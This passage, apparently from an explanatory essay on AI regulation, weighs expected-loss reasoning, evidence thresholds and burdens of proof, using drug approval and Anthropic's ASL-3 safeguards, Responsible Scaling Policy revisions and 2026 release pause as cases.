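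The group also wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The calculation should include this. If half of the $5 billion loss would happen without the model, the safeguard prevents only $2.5 billion and pays for itself if the probability is above 0.4%, instead of 0.2%. But marginal risk is itself uncertain, and a government that waited for an exact figure would face the same dilemma.

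### If weak evidence is enough

Critics of low standards of evidence reply that anyone can find weak evidence for anything. A creationist can cite the complexity of life as evidence of a designer, and someone who dislikes a technology can imagine a disaster it might cause.

Calculating average losses doesn't solve this by itself, because someone who makes up both the probability and the loss can justify any restriction. Even a one-in-a-million chance justifies spending $100 million if the imagined loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

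A government can also overspend on safeguards when nobody is making up claims. Suppose campaigners bring it 100 possible harms, each with a claimed probability of 1% and the same loss and safeguard as in the worked decision. If the true probabilities average 0.1%, paying for all 100 safeguards would cost $1 billion and prevent an expected $500 million in losses. Claims with little data behind them are more prone to being exaggerated, because there is little evidence to correct a high estimate and the most frightening claims attract the most attention.

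This is the best argument for an evidence threshold, but it is really an argument against taking an advocate's number at face value, and the remedy is to use a better number. If similar claims have usually turned out to be ten times too high, the government should use 0.1% instead of 1%, and the safeguard then fails the ordinary test. The government can also ask for a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen and an estimate of the harm the restriction could do. A flat ban on acting on weak evidence would reject any correct claims along with the exaggerated ones.

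### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof settles what happens when the evidence is missing. Changing it can reverse the outcome without any change in the probability.

| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The maker has to show that the drug is safe and works | The drug stays off the market |
| Most software | A regulator or an injured customer has to show harm | The product stays on sale |
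| Anthropic's policy from October 2024 | The company has to show that a model is well short of a dangerous ability | The company strengthens its safeguards |

Requiring evidence of safety before approving a drug can prevent disasters, but it also makes patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to be good. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for more evidence of its safety. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

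The rule is harder to apply to AI because a drug stays the same after its trials and has a defined use, whereas AI developers replace their models within months and customers use them for almost anything. Drug regulators also weigh a drug's harms against its benefits rather than demanding proof of zero risk, so an AI regulator that required a company to rule out every catastrophe would be stricter than they are.

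### What Anthropic did when it could not rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The concern was that a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons such as biological ones. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it didn't approach the threshold for the safeguards.

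Anthropic acted sensibly in adding safeguards when it could not rule out a danger, because it had specific evidence that this model was closer to the threshold and because the safeguards' burden was small compared with the harm of a biological attack. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and software that blocks a narrow range of harmful requests. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and add moderate computing costs. It also said that it might return to its earlier protections if further evaluation showed they were enough. Acting provisionally in this way is the lowest-cost choice for a suspected flaw in the worked decision.

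In February 2026, Anthropic was again more willing to take measures that required little effort than ones that required a lot. Its policy required a written case about the dangers of misalignment once a model passed a certain level of ability in AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed that level, but that ruling out that it had was becoming "increasingly difficult", and published a report on the risk anyway.

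Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. In the earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the newest version on 2 December 2026, the company will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The requirement that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for some dangers but doesn't promise to meet it on its own for all of them. It would delay its work to meet the standard if it had a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor were already meeting the standard.

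The burden of proof has therefore hardly moved, but a developer that fails to meet it now faces a much weaker consequence. Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also found that its models did too well on its biological risk tests for the results to show that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that it was high. This "zone of ambiguity" was enough reason for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. That fits the worked decision, because a more burdensome measure needs a higher probability to justify it.

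thezvi's newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The critics have a strong point, since a promise to hold back when the evidence is unclear is useful only if the company keeps it in those cases.

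Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company can declare that it has been met based on progress it either observes or expects. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

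On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Although a pause is expensive, Anthropic can end it whenever the evidence improves, but it can't undo harm from a model it has already released.
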